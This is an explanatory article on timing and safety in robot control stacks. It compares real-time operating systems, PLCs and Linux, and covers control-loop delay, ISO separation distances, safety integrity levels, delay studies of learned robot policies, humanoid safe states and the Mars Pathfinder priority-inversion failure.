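# Does safe robot control need a real-time operating system? How real-time systems, PLCs, Linux and software-only robots compare

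## How a software command becomes robot motion, and what can stop it

Several layers of software and electronics convert an instruction such as "move the cup" into the motion of a robot's motors, and each layer makes the command more detailed. Sometimes the command is dangerous because the arm would swing too fast or a person is standing in the way. The robot is then safe only if something along the path can refuse, limit or stop the command before it does harm.

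Makers of industrial robots have traditionally given that job to dedicated controllers with predictable timing. Many newer robots, including many that run large AI models, rely mainly on ordinary Linux computers. This raises the question of whether safe control needs a real-time operating system (RTOS), which limits how long an urgent task can wait before it runs. The layers of a robot work at very different speeds, so it helps to follow one command through all of them before answering.

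### From instruction to motor

A command such as "Move the cup" first goes to a planner, which breaks the task into steps. In many current robots, the planner is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in both camera images and text. These models are large and therefore slow. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), Helix, the control system the American company Figure built for its humanoid robots, ran a seven-billion-parameter model only 7 to 9 times a second (7–9 hertz, or Hz). Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, from November 2026, also pairs a model that plans with a model that generates movement. It runs on cloud servers, which adds further delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

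The next step is the learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor data and instructions into robot actions. A policy usually outputs a batch of future actions at once. In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a policy to move a cup with a UR10e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots. The arm carried out 25 actions at 20 Hz and then waited for the next batch, so it moved for 1.25 seconds based on a single observation of the table. The humanoid in *WB-WAM* (2026) went one second between observations. If somebody reaches for the cup between observations, the current batch of actions doesn't account for their hand.

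Twenty targets a second would make an arm jerk, so a trajectory generator adds intermediate targets. In *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), the policy produced actions at 25 Hz, one every 40 milliseconds (ms), but the arm took commands at 125 Hz, so the software split each action into five even steps of 8 ms. Newer arms take commands more often. Universal Robots' *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide* lists a 500 Hz control loop for the company's current series.

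The joint controller then compares where each joint is with where it should be and works out the effort that will close the gap. On the research arm of the German maker Franka Robotics, an outside computer can send joint commands at 1,000 Hz (1 kHz), according to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*. This layer used to be the preserve of hand-written code, but no longer is. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a policy that sets joint targets at 200 Hz and a second, much smaller neural network that turns them into actuator commands at 1 kHz. The small network replaced 109,504 lines of C++. (Figure has since unveiled a successor, Helix 2.5.)

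The last stage is the motor drive, the power electronics that regulate the current in the motor's windings and so its torque. Published rates for this layer are scarce. *Real-time quintic Hermite interpolation for robot trajectory execution* recounts that Kröger and Wahl reached 10 kHz in 2010 by accessing the drives of a Stäubli arm directly. An anonymous web survey, *The 2026 Standard Stack*, puts modern drives at 10 to 40 kHz. That range is plausible, but the survey is not strong evidence for it.

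| Layer | What it outputs | Typical rate | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | the next step of the task | 7–9 Hz | 110–140 ms |
| Learned policy | target positions or movements | 20–200 Hz | 5–50 ms |
| Trajectory generator | closely spaced targets | 125 Hz–1 kHz | 1–8 ms |
| Joint controller | torques or motor commands | 500 Hz–1 kHz | 1–2 ms |
| Motor drive | current in the windings | 10–40 kHz | 0.025–0.1 ms |

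The bottom layer in the table runs more than a thousand times as fast as the top one. The fast layers turn the slow planner's mistakes into motion, so any safeguard meant to catch those mistakes has to be as fast as those layers.

### Predictable, not fast

A robot can receive commands at a high update rate and still have high latency, which is the delay between an event and the response to it. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the first version of Google DeepMind's system, which sent its robot 50 actions a second but had a delay of about 250 ms between a camera image and the actions based on it. The rate was high only because each model output contained several actions.

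Latency also varies, and this variation is called jitter. Designers tend to quote the rate they intended. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a small tabletop arm was supposed to run at 30 Hz, so that a batch of ten actions would last a third of a second. Bench measurements gave 18.5 to 19.9 Hz, at which the same ten actions take just over half a second. The difference hardly matters in a tabletop experiment, but it could matter a great deal for a protective stop.

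A deadline is the time by which a task must finish. In *Introduction to Real-time Systems*, Kay (2016) sorts systems into three classes by the effect of a missed deadline. In hard real time, a single missed deadline counts as a system failure. In soft real time, a late result is still useful, but less so than one on time, as when a video call stutters. In firm real time, which falls between the two, a late result is worthless but the system carries on.

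The Franka arm has a deadline every millisecond. The network round trip, the computation on the user's computer and the robot's own processing must together take less than 1 ms. According to Franka's *Minimum system and network requirements*, the robot discards a late packet and extrapolates the motion from earlier points or, if the user was commanding torques, repeats the last ones it received. It stops after 20 discarded packets in a row. The deadline is therefore firm for a single packet, but 20 consecutive misses amount to a failure. Before stopping, the arm can move for up to about 20 ms on extrapolated motion or repeated torques.

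The computer doing this work must always respond on time, but it doesn't have to be fast. Suppose a stop command must take effect within 10 ms. A computer that usually responds in 0.1 ms but occasionally takes 50 ms does not meet the requirement, while one that always takes 8 ms does. Average response times hide these occasional delays. A 1 kHz loop runs 3.6 million times an hour, so a computer that is late once in a million cycles is late three or four times an hour. This is why Kay defines real time by a guaranteed schedule rather than low latency. Kay adds that the operating system can guarantee only its own part, so badly written code on a real-time operating system still misses deadlines.

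A real-time operating system (RTOS), such as QNX or Zephyr, limits how long an urgent task can wait before it runs. A general-purpose operating system, such as ordinary Linux, is designed for high average throughput and has no such limit. Many robots also run ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, on top of Linux. Despite its name, ROS 2 is middleware that passes messages between robot programs. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeats a fixed cycle of reading its inputs, running its program and setting its outputs.

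In a software-only robot, the added limits exist only in application code, and no independent device can block a command. Such a robot could run on an RTOS. Its limits would then act on time, as long as the code containing them was correct and still running.

### The execution boundary

The execution boundary is the last point at which something can refuse, limit or stop a command before it becomes motion, together with the mechanism that does so. The term comes from recent design discussions, whereas safety standards use the terms "safety function" and "protective stop". One source is *Physical AI Safety* (2026), a set of design notes posted in May on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face. The notes cover smart-home devices, not robot arms or PLCs, but one of their examples applies well to robots too. In it, a heating function has a maximum running time of ten minutes, after which it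 stops even if the temperature sensor has failed.

Other papers propose much the same idea under other names. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) calls for a "control boundary", where an AI agent proposes an action and a separate layer decides whether it may run now. That layer must also be able to interrupt a running action, since a check made only at the start cannot account for a person who walks in halfway through. Barak Or's research review, *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), calls for an independent "authorization boundary". Its core formal claim is that a model can assign a high probability to an action that is not permissible in the current state of the world, which is a modest claim and hard to dispute.

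A boundary can follow quite simple rules. Thea, the robot agent in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), takes a fresh distance reading before the robot moves. It blocks navigation when no direction is clear, shortens a movement that would go too far, and halts after too many failures.

Four questions apply to any such boundary, whatever hardware it runs on:

1. Can a command go round it?
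2. How long can it take to react?
3. What happens when it fails?
4. What evidence supports it?

To stop the model from bypassing safety checks, Thea's designers place them where it "can neither skip nor persuade them". *ETA* (2026) likewise sends every physical command through an interface that must authorise it. Both are good ways to constrain the model, but they do not cover another program on the same robot that opens its own connection to the motors. Some commands also enter partway down the control stack. Policies may output velocities or direct torques, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Franka lets a user command torques alone, in which case the robot ignores motion-generator signals, so a speed limit inside the trajectory generator would not apply. On the *WB-WAM* humanoid, body movements pass through a tracking controller while hand movements go straight out as joint commands,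 so a check in the tracking controller would miss the hands.

Reaction time has to be the worst case, counted from the event to the moment the motion changes. It includes the sensor, the computation, the network and the drive, and a fast processor in the middle does not make up for a slow camera in front of it. (What a moving robot does during the delay is the subject of the next section.)

When the boundary itself fails, the machine should go to a safe state, for instance standing still with motor power removed. The safe state depends on the machine, since a humanoid that loses motor power falls over. A common way to detect failure is a watchdog, a timer that forces a safe reaction unless the program it watches keeps resetting it. Franka's limit of 20 lost packets works similarly, so the arm soon stops if the user's computer crashes. But a watchdog only detects missing signals, so it won't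 stop a program that sends harmful commands on time.

Successful demonstrations are poor evidence that a robot is safe, because the failures that matter are meant to be very rare. A thousand hours without an accident cannot show that a stop fails less than once in a million hours. Safety engineers state the question more exactly, but only for a particular class of functions.

### Control functions and safety functions

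A control function is meant to do the task well, such as reaching the cup, holding it level and putting it down gently. A safety function is one whose failure raises the risk of injury, such as a protective stop when a person comes too close. The two are easy to confuse because they may share a motor and sometimes a sensor. Figure writes that its 1 kHz network ensures that every motion is executed "smoothly, safely, and stably". Good balance surely makes a humanoid less dangerous, but *Introducing Helix 02* gives no failure rate for the network, and without one nobody can rely on it as they would on a protective stop. Franka's packet limit does stop the arm, but Franka documents it as a communication error, not a safety function.

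For safety functions, engineers start from PFHd, the average rate, per hour, at which the function fails dangerously. "Dangerously" means that the function would not act if somebody needed it. It does not mean that an injury follows. Two standard scales build on this figure. The performance level (PL), from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, runs from a to e, with e the most reliable. The safety integrity level (SIL), from IEC 61508 and its machinery counterpart IEC 62061, runs from 1 to 3 for machines. The upper three performance levels compare as follows:

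| Performance level | PFHd, per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure, in continuous use | SIL with a matching PFHd |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL c | at least 10⁻⁶, below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 years | SIL 1 |
| PL d | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years | SIL 2 |
| PL e | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years | SIL 3 |

A thousand robots running around the clock accumulate 8.76 million hours a year. At PL d, the level that robot standards often require, the safety function would fail dangerously about one to nine times a year across that fleet. A failure causes harm only if the function is needed before anyone notices the fault, which is one reason safety controllers test themselves. A low PFHd alone is not enough for a performance level, because ISO 13849-1 also sets requirements for the circuit's structure, how many faults it detects, and the measures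 against design errors, including software errors.

Both scales apply to a whole function, from the sensor to the device that removes motor power, and the failure rates of the parts add up. If a sensor has a PFHd of 3 × 10⁻⁷, a controller 2 × 10⁻⁸ and a drive 10⁻⁷, the total is 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. That is in the band for PL d, even though the controller alone is in the band for PL e. NVIDIA describes its IGX Thor robot computer as having a "SIL 3 capable" safety section with its own power, inputs and outputs. This separation is useful because a crash in the AI software doesn't necessarily disable the safety section. But "capable" describes only a component, so the robot maker still has to show what level the complete stop function achieves.

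PFHd also does not measure whether the safety function was specified correctly. If the designer assumed a shorter delay than the robot has, a protective stop can reach PL e and still trigger when the person is already too close.

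## Why a late command can be a dangerous one

How much a delay matters depends on what the command is for. A delay of a few extra milliseconds in a joint command can make the joint shake. A protective stop can safely take a tenth of a second if the person was far enough away when it began. A learned policy can run nearly half a second behind events and do little damage, but only in conditions close to those it was trained in.

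### Delay can make a control loop unstable

The joint controller corrects each joint's position in a feedback loop, so the timing of every correction matters. Suppose a joint has started to swing slightly from side to side. A well-timed push opposes each swing, and the swinging dies out. If the push arrives half a cycle late, the joint is already on the other side of its target, so the push drives it further away and the swinging grows.

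Engineers express this lag as an angle. A full cycle of the oscillation is 360 degrees, so a lag of half a cycle is 180 degrees. The motor, gears and electronics already cause some lag, and the phase margin is how much more the loop can take before the total reaches 180 degrees and the loop becomes unstable. Engineers measure it at the crossover frequency, where a correction comes back round the loop the same size as the error that prompted it. The tutorial *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) gives delay in the loop as one reason to keep enough phase margin.

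A delay of t seconds takes up f·t cycles of an oscillation at f hertz, so the cost is easy to work out:

phase margin lost = 360 · f · t degrees

At a crossover frequency of 10 Hz, a delay of 1 ms reduces the phase margin by 3.6 degrees, and a delay of 10 ms reduces it by 36. As the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) explains, dividing the phase margin by the crossover frequency gives the delay margin, the additional delay that would make the loop unstable. A loop with a phase margin of 60 degrees at 10 Hz has a delay margin of 16.7 ms. If the designer raises the crossover frequency to 50 Hz so that the joint corrects errors faster, and the phase margin stays at 60 degrees, the delay margin falls to 3.3 ms.

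Zhao, Paine and colleagues (2015), in *Stability and Performance Limits of Latency-Prone Distributed Feedback Controllers*, simulated several kinds of robot actuator and found that they began to oscillate once the phase margin fell below about 50 degrees, well before it reached zero. By that measure, the 10 Hz loop with a 60-degree margin can lose only 10 degrees, which takes just 2.8 ms of added delay.

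Delay affects some parts of a controller more than others. Zhao and colleagues separated stiffness feedback, which pushes in proportion to the position error, from damping feedback, which resists velocity. They examined delays of 1 to 5 ms, typical of a processor mounted at the joint, and 5 to 25 ms, typical of a central computer. Delaying the damping feedback reduced the phase margin far more than delaying the stiffness feedback. They therefore moved the damping calculation to the joint and left the stiffness calculation on the slower central computer, where it can use a model of the whole robot. On a real mobile base, this split allowed much stiffer control and more accurate tracking than running both parts centrally.

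A robot can therefore move stably with a slow and somewhat irregular main computer, as long as a fast, regular processor closes the loops that cannot tolerate delay. The choice of operating system depends on which loops run on the main computer and how high their crossover frequencies are.

### Jitter is harder to design for than constant delay

If a delay is always 5 ms, the designer can subtract the phase lag it causes from the phase margin and lower the controller's gains, or have the software predict where the joint will be 5 ms from now. With jitter, the delay varies, so there is no fixed delay to correct for. The controller can measure the current interval only after it has ended.

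A control loop can be stable at both its shortest and its longest sampling interval and still become unstable when the interval varies, so testing only those two cases is not enough. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (Schwarzmann and Lunze, 2026) describes a loop that was stable when every interval was 15% too long and when every interval was 15% too short, but diverged when long and short intervals alternated.

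Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the error has two parts, position p and velocity v. After a short interval, p becomes 0.5p + 2v and v becomes 0.5v. After a long interval, p becomes 0.5p and v becomes 2p + 0.5v. Either rule, repeated on its own, eventually shrinks both parts toward zero. Alternating the rules makes the error grow about 4.5-fold every two steps, because each rule amplifies the part the other has just made large.

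Schwarzmann and Lunze also show how to design a controller that tolerates jitter. They split the model of the machine into a part with perfect timing and a part containing only the effect of jitter. They then calculate the maximum amplification of a signal through the jitter part and through the rest of the loop. If the product of the two is less than one, no sequence of early and late intervals can make the loop unstable. Their most jitter-tolerant design sacrificed some performance when the timing was perfect. The proof covers only linear systems, and a robot arm is approximately linear only for small movements around a given pose.

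The method needs a bound on the jitter, which the designer takes from a timing specification or from measurements. A real-time operating system can provide that specification. With ordinary Linux, the designer has only measurements, so the bound is the longest delay seen so far, and the proof no longer holds if a longer one occurs. Another common remedy is for the software to hold each result and release it at a fixed moment in the cycle, which turns jitter into a constant delay. This has the same weakness, because it works only if the calculation always finishes before the release.

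### Every tenth of a second needs more distance

A protective stop triggered by an approaching person raises a simpler problem. While the robot is reacting and braking, the person keeps walking. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out a formula for the separation this requires, and its content is now part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2:2025, as Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards* notes. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

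S = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + B + C + Z

S is the separation at which the stop must begin. The person walks towards the robot at speed v_h throughout the reaction time T_r and the stopping time T_s. The robot travels at speed v_r until it starts to brake, then covers a braking distance B. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

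Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving towards them at 1 m/s and a stop that takes 0.3 seconds. If the robot brakes steadily, B is half of 1 × 0.3, or 0.15 m. Without the allowances C and Z, the distances are:

| Reaction time | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.50 m | 0.01 m | 0.15 m | 0.66 m |
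| 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.28 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 m | 1.93 m |
| 1.25 s | 2.48 m | 1.25 m | 0.15 m | 3.88 m |

Each millisecond of reaction time adds 2.6 mm. An operating system that cuts a scheduling delay from 1 ms to 0.1 ms therefore removes a little over 2 mm, far too little to matter in a factory. In a 50 Hz joint loop, however, a 1 ms delay would reduce the phase margin by 18 degrees. Rare long delays are the ones that matter for a protective stop.

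Suppose the designer measured a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and set the separation at 0.89 m, but the computer occasionally takes 0.5 seconds. The person and the robot close the gap at 2.6 m/s and meet after 0.34 seconds. The robot has not started to brake by then, so it hits the person at full speed.

The designer can allow for the longer delay by slowing the robot down. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and the same braking force, the robot would have to move at about 0.09 m/s instead of 1 m/s to keep the separation at 0.89 m. The speed has to drop this much because most of the separation allows for the distance the person walks, which slowing the robot does not reduce. A bounded reaction time is therefore safer and also worth money to a factory, because it lets the robot work faster in less space.

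The last row of the table shows why a learned policy makes a poor protective stop. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out how long such a policy takes to react to a sudden event. The reaction is fastest when the event happens just before the policy takes in a new image, because the robot then waits only for the model to compute its answer. If the event happens just after, the robot responds only when the next round of computation has finished. The cup-moving arm described earlier carried out 1.25 seconds of motion per observation. Even if its model had computed instantly, a person who stepped forward at the wrong moment would have needed almost four metres of clearance.

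### Learned policies act on old images

Delay also affects what a policy decides, even when nobody is nearby. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) describes a batch of actions as a plan that starts at the moment of the camera image. The robot has moved by the time the plan arrives, so the software has to skip the part that is already out of date. In Chen's simulations, an existing method for speeding up a policy succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts when the robot paused to wait for each plan. It succeeded in only 20 when the robot kept moving during the computation, because the software lost track of how much of each plan the arm had carried out. Adding up the planned movements correctly raised the figure to 47.

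The best evidence on safety comes from Liu and Thapa Magar's *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026). They tested π0.5, a widely used policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on ten simulated tasks in which an arm picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. They varied the angle of the main camera (as in training, or rotated by 30, 45 or 60 degrees) and the delay before a new plan took effect (0, 50, 100, 200 or 400 ms). For each of the 20 combinations, they ran the same 200 episodes (4,000 in all) with the same starting positions and random numbers, so differences between combinations come from the camera and the delay, not from easier or harder starts.

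An episode counted as a safety violation if the robot moved an object that was not part of the task by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kg. The violation rates at the two extremes were:

| Camera | No delay | 400 ms delay | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 4.5% | 8.0% | 3.5 points |
| Rotated by 60 degrees | 21.5% | 58.5% | 37 points |

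The two increases differ by 33.5 percentage points. This difference, called the interaction, is the extra risk from having both problems at once, beyond what they cause separately. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 25 to 43 points, and it was positive in all ten tasks. In one episode, the robot put the bowl on the plate safely with the delay alone and with the rotated camera alone. With both, it swept across the table, knocked a different bowl 19 cm and pressed on the table with 201 newtons of force.

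Liu and Thapa Magar explain this in terms of a safety margin. The rotated camera makes the arm's movements less accurate, which uses up some of the clearance around other objects, and delay uses up more. The arm hits nothing until the clearance is gone, so two problems that are each harmless alone can together cause a collision. If a manufacturer tests unfamiliar camera positions only on a fast computer, and slow computation only in a familiar scene, the robot could pass both tests and still be dangerous.

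The result comes from one policy, one family of tasks and one kind of disturbance, all in simulation, and a violation may be as minor as nudging a bowl. A camera 60 degrees out of place is a severe disturbance, and at 30 degrees the study found no reliable interaction. The delay was constant within each run, so the study does not measure the effect of jitter. The robot also used the simplest way of running a policy during computation. Methods that compensate for delay would probably reduce the effect, though Liu and Thapa Magar doubt that they would remove it.

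Those bowls moved only when the robot touched them. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used moving targets in *VLALagBench*, a benchmark with four simulated tasks: dropping a package into a moving basket, setting a bowl down on a moving plate, grasping a bowl from a moving cabinet, and pulling open a drawer in a moving cabinet. They ran three policies at target speeds from 0.001 to 0.2 m/s and with delays of up to 250 ms, and measured each success rate over 200 attempts.

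When targets barely moved, a 200 ms delay changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When they moved at 0.1 m/s, a 100 ms delay cut its success at setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success at grasping fell less, from 86.5% to 74%. Wen and colleagues attribute such differences to two causes.

One cause is the precision the task requires. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and a plate moving at 0.1 m/s travels 2 cm in 200 ms, which is two-thirds of that tolerance. The basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide, so it allows a much larger error. The other cause is stopping and starting. A robot that halts while its policy computes falls behind a moving target, and at a 200 ms delay these halts slowed π0.5's approach to the basket by 34%. When the robot kept moving during the computation, π0.5's success with a basket moving at 0.1 m/s rose from 48.5%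 to 81.5%. The same change barely helped another policy, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, whose success rose only from 30% to 32%.

How often a policy takes a new image also matters. A policy with no delay that takes one at every fifth step acts on images that are 100 ms old on average, while a policy with a 50 ms delay that takes one at every step acts on images that are 50 ms old.

Wen and colleagues fitted a simple model in which delay has the same effect as a faster-moving target. For π0.5 on a robot that halts to compute, their coefficients imply that a 200 ms delay makes setting down the bowl about as hard as if the plate were moving 1.9 times as fast. For dropping the package into the basket, the factor is about 1.55. The model's predictions of π0.5's success rates at delays left out of the fitting were typically off by 5.7 points.

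VLALagBench measures task success, not safety. A robot that stands still while it computes does worse at the task but may be less dangerous to a bystander. In Liu and Thapa Magar's experiment, however, violations mostly occurred when the robot failed its task, so a policy that fails more often because of delay probably also knocks into more things.

A real-time operating system would do little about this. Most of the delay is the time a large neural network takes to compute, and scheduling the network promptly does not shorten that time. Better hardware, smaller models and more frequent observations help. But even a fast policy can be late in an unfamiliar scene, so the execution boundary needs its own sensors and deadline.

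### The safe state decides how long timing matters

So far the aim has been to stop the robot in time, which is usually enough for a fixed arm. When a safety device removes motor power, spring-loaded brakes hold the joints, and the arm stays where it is without further computation. This is a passive safe state. The device must act within a known time, but once the arm is at rest, the control computer can be late or even crash without causing harm.

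Many older standards assume this. The driverless-truck standard ISO 3691-4 covers machines that "remain stable in the absence of power", according to *Driverless industrial trucks and their systems*, a notice from the British standards body BSI. But a second article called *Physical AI Safety*, which Abhinandan Gill-Lakhowal wrote for the trade magazine Automation World in November 2026, warns that stopping an action midway can create risks of its own. For example, an arm that stops halfway through moving a heavy part leaves the part hanging in the air. The article advises engineers to test the robot by withdrawing permission at random points and to record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator.

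A drone has no such state while it is flying. If its motors stop at a height of 5 m, it hits the ground a second later at about 36 km/h. Its safe state is a controlled descent, which is called an active safe state because the sensors, software and motors all have to keep working. The controller is then part of the safety function, so phase margin and jitter still matter during the emergency.

The same is true of a balancing humanoid, which behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground and nothing corrects it, a slight lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.3 seconds. If the balance controller pauses for 10 ms, the lean grows by only about 3%, and the robot can probably recover. If it pauses for half a second, the lean grows fivefold, and a fall may be unavoidable. The balance controller therefore needs a guarantee against long pauses, but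 not microsecond timing.

Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told Mint that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Cutting the power is the standard emergency stop for a robot arm, but with a humanoid it can injure the person it is meant to protect.

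Designers can make a robot less dependent on active control. The German company Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself rather than toppling outwards. This approach still needs working control in the last moments before the fall. Dexmate, an American company, puts the arms on a heavy wheeled base that stays upright without power, which restores the passive safe state.

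China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, include timing figures. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that a robot must update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second (200 Hz) and finish each whole-body motion calculation within 20 ms. The standards also recommend a joint control cycle of no more than 1 ms. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion-control part, said that below 200 Hz a humanoid can hardly move, or moves awkwardly. These are conditions for moving well, and a robot could meet all of them and still have no proven way of coming safely to rest after a fault.

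An international safety standard is still being developed. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume fixed or statically stable machines. According to BSI, ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces.

The ISO 25785-1 standard is meant to fill the gap. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing machines. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the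 American trade association A3, gave May 2028 as the target publication date.

ISO 25785-1 applies only to industrial workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, a narrower market than the makers have in mind, and it excludes airborne robots. It would not cover a humanoid sold for home use, even though that robot could fall on someone in the same way.

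## What a real-time operating system guarantees

A protective stop or a balance controller needs a limit on how long it can be delayed. Engineers usually use an RTOS to get that limit when the processor also has other work to do. The RTOS schedules tasks by a rule simple enough that an engineer can calculate, before the robot moves, how late each task can be.

### Urgent tasks run first

Most commercial RTOSes use fixed-priority preemptive scheduling, according to Davis's University of York lecture slides, *Uniprocessor Real-Time Scheduling*. The engineer divides the software into tasks and gives each one a fixed priority. When a timer fires or a sensor sends a signal, the processor pauses the running task while the kernel, the core of the operating system, marks the task that handles the event as ready. If that task has a higher priority than the paused one, the kernel saves the paused task's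 state and starts the higher-priority task at once, which is called preemption. When the higher-priority task finishes, the kernel runs the ready task with the next highest priority.

Unlike an ordinary operating system, an RTOS is not designed to let every program make progress, so a low-priority task may wait a long time.

Priority in this scheme means urgency, not importance. If every task must finish before it is next due to start, the best fixed order gives the highest priority to the task that runs most often. For independent tasks, this order meets all the deadlines if any fixed order can.

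Take a robot controller with three tasks:

| Task | Priority | Runs every | Longest run time | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor | high | 1 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Joint controller | middle | 2 ms | 0.4 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Communications | low | 5 ms | 1 ms | 1.6 ms |

A task's response time runs from when it is due to start until it finishes, including any time spent waiting for other tasks. The figures in the last column come from response-time analysis.

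### Calculating the longest delay

NC State University's *Response Time Analysis Concepts for Software* (2025) describes the method in plain steps. Assume that every event happens at the same moment, which is the worst case, and add up the work. Then check whether more work arrived in the meantime, add that too, and repeat until nothing new arrives. As a formula:

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ

R is the task's longest response time, and C is its own longest run time. B is the blocking time, which is how long the task may wait for a lower-priority task to release something they share, such as a block of memory. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, which runs once every Tⱼ and takes up to Cⱼ each time. ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ is R / Tⱼ rounded up, which gives the number of times task j can start during R.

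R appears on both sides, so the engineer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing. For the communications task, with no blocking:

1. Its own work takes 1 ms.
2. During 1 ms, the monitor and the joint controller each run once, which gives 1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.5 ms.
3. During 1.5 ms, the monitor runs a second time, which gives 1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 ms.
4. During 1.6 ms, nothing else starts, so the answer is 1.6 ms.

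The joint controller waits for one run of the monitor and finishes within 0.5 ms. The monitor never waits for another task and finishes within 0.1 ms. All three tasks meet their deadlines, and the processor is idle half the time.

Spare capacity alone would not have been enough to meet the deadline. If the engineer gave communications the highest priority, the same monitor code on the same processor could wait 1 ms and finish after 1.1 ms, when its next run is already due. Davis shows the same effect for CAN, the network that connects the computers inside most cars. Across 10,000 simulated sets of messages, networks with the best priorities typically reached about 80% load before a message was late, compared with 30% or less for networks with random priorities.

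An event that occurs just after the monitor has read its sensor goes undetected until the next run, up to 1 ms later. Adding the monitor's 0.1 ms gives a worst case of 1.1 ms for the software. The robot's reaction time also includes the delays of the sensor and the drive.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula needs the longest run time of every task, which is hard to find on a modern processor. The same code runs faster when its data is in the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor, and slower when another core is using the main memory. The longest run time is even harder to find for neural networks. The software and graphics chips that run them are built for good average speed, and their delays vary widely, according to *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026). Measurements therefore give only an estimate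 of the longest run time.

Fixed priorities limit the damage from a wrong estimate. If a bug makes the joint controller run forever, the monitor still interrupts it every millisecond and can stop the arm, but communications, which have a lower priority, never run again. Fixed priorities don't protect lower-priority tasks from higher-priority ones, so if the monitor itself runs forever, no other task gets the processor. This is one reason to add a watchdog outside the processor. Another scheduling method, earliest deadline first, can use a processor's full capacity, but Davis warns that an overload under this method can make every task late.

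The calculation should also include the time the operating system spends switching between tasks, handling interrupts and checking the clock. Davis gives the example of an RTOS that checks for due tasks only once every 2 ms. A task with a period of 5 ms then starts at 0, 6, 10 and 16 ms. Its intervals alternate between 6 ms and 4 ms, which can make a control loop unstable, as the previous section showed.

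Even the mathematics used to guarantee response times can be wrong. In the mid-1990s, researchers published a version of response-time analysis for CAN. More than 500 later papers cited it, and carmakers built millions of cars with networks analysed in this way. Davis and three colleagues showed in 2007 that it could underestimate response times. In one example, it predicted 3 ms for a message that could take 3.5 ms and had a deadline of 3.25 ms. The commercial tool used for several Volvo models avoided the error because it assumed the worst possible blocking for every message.

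### Mars Pathfinder missed deadlines on an RTOS

Blocking, represented by the term B, caused repeated computer resets in 1997 on Mars Pathfinder, a NASA spacecraft that had landed on Mars that July. The spacecraft ran VxWorks, a commercial RTOS from Wind River. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, explained the failure in a widely copied email, *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997).

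The spacecraft's instruments exchanged data over a shared connection in cycles of 0.125 seconds. A high-priority task distributed the data from each cycle. Another task, with an even higher priority, set up the next cycle and checked that the distribution had finished. A low-priority task handled the weather instrument. The failure happened in five steps:

1. The weather task took a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. This one protected a list inside the operating system.
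2. Several medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it still held the lock.
3. The distribution task needed the same lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task could not continue and release the lock.
5. The next cycle came round, the checking task found the distribution unfinished, and the software reset the computer.

Engineers call this priority inversion because medium-priority work holds up a higher-priority task. The RTOS followed its rule at every step, but the delay had no bound because it depended on how long the medium-priority tasks ran.

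The standard remedy is priority inheritance. While a low-priority task holds a lock that an urgent task needs, it takes on the urgent task's priority, so medium-priority work cannot interrupt it. Jones and Reeves (1997) trace the technique to a 1990 paper by Lui Sha, Ragunathan Rajkumar and John Lehoczky. VxWorks already offered it, but Wind River had left it off by default in this part of the system to improve speed. Reeves wrote that the team "just missed it", and the team later turned the option on and sent the change to Mars.

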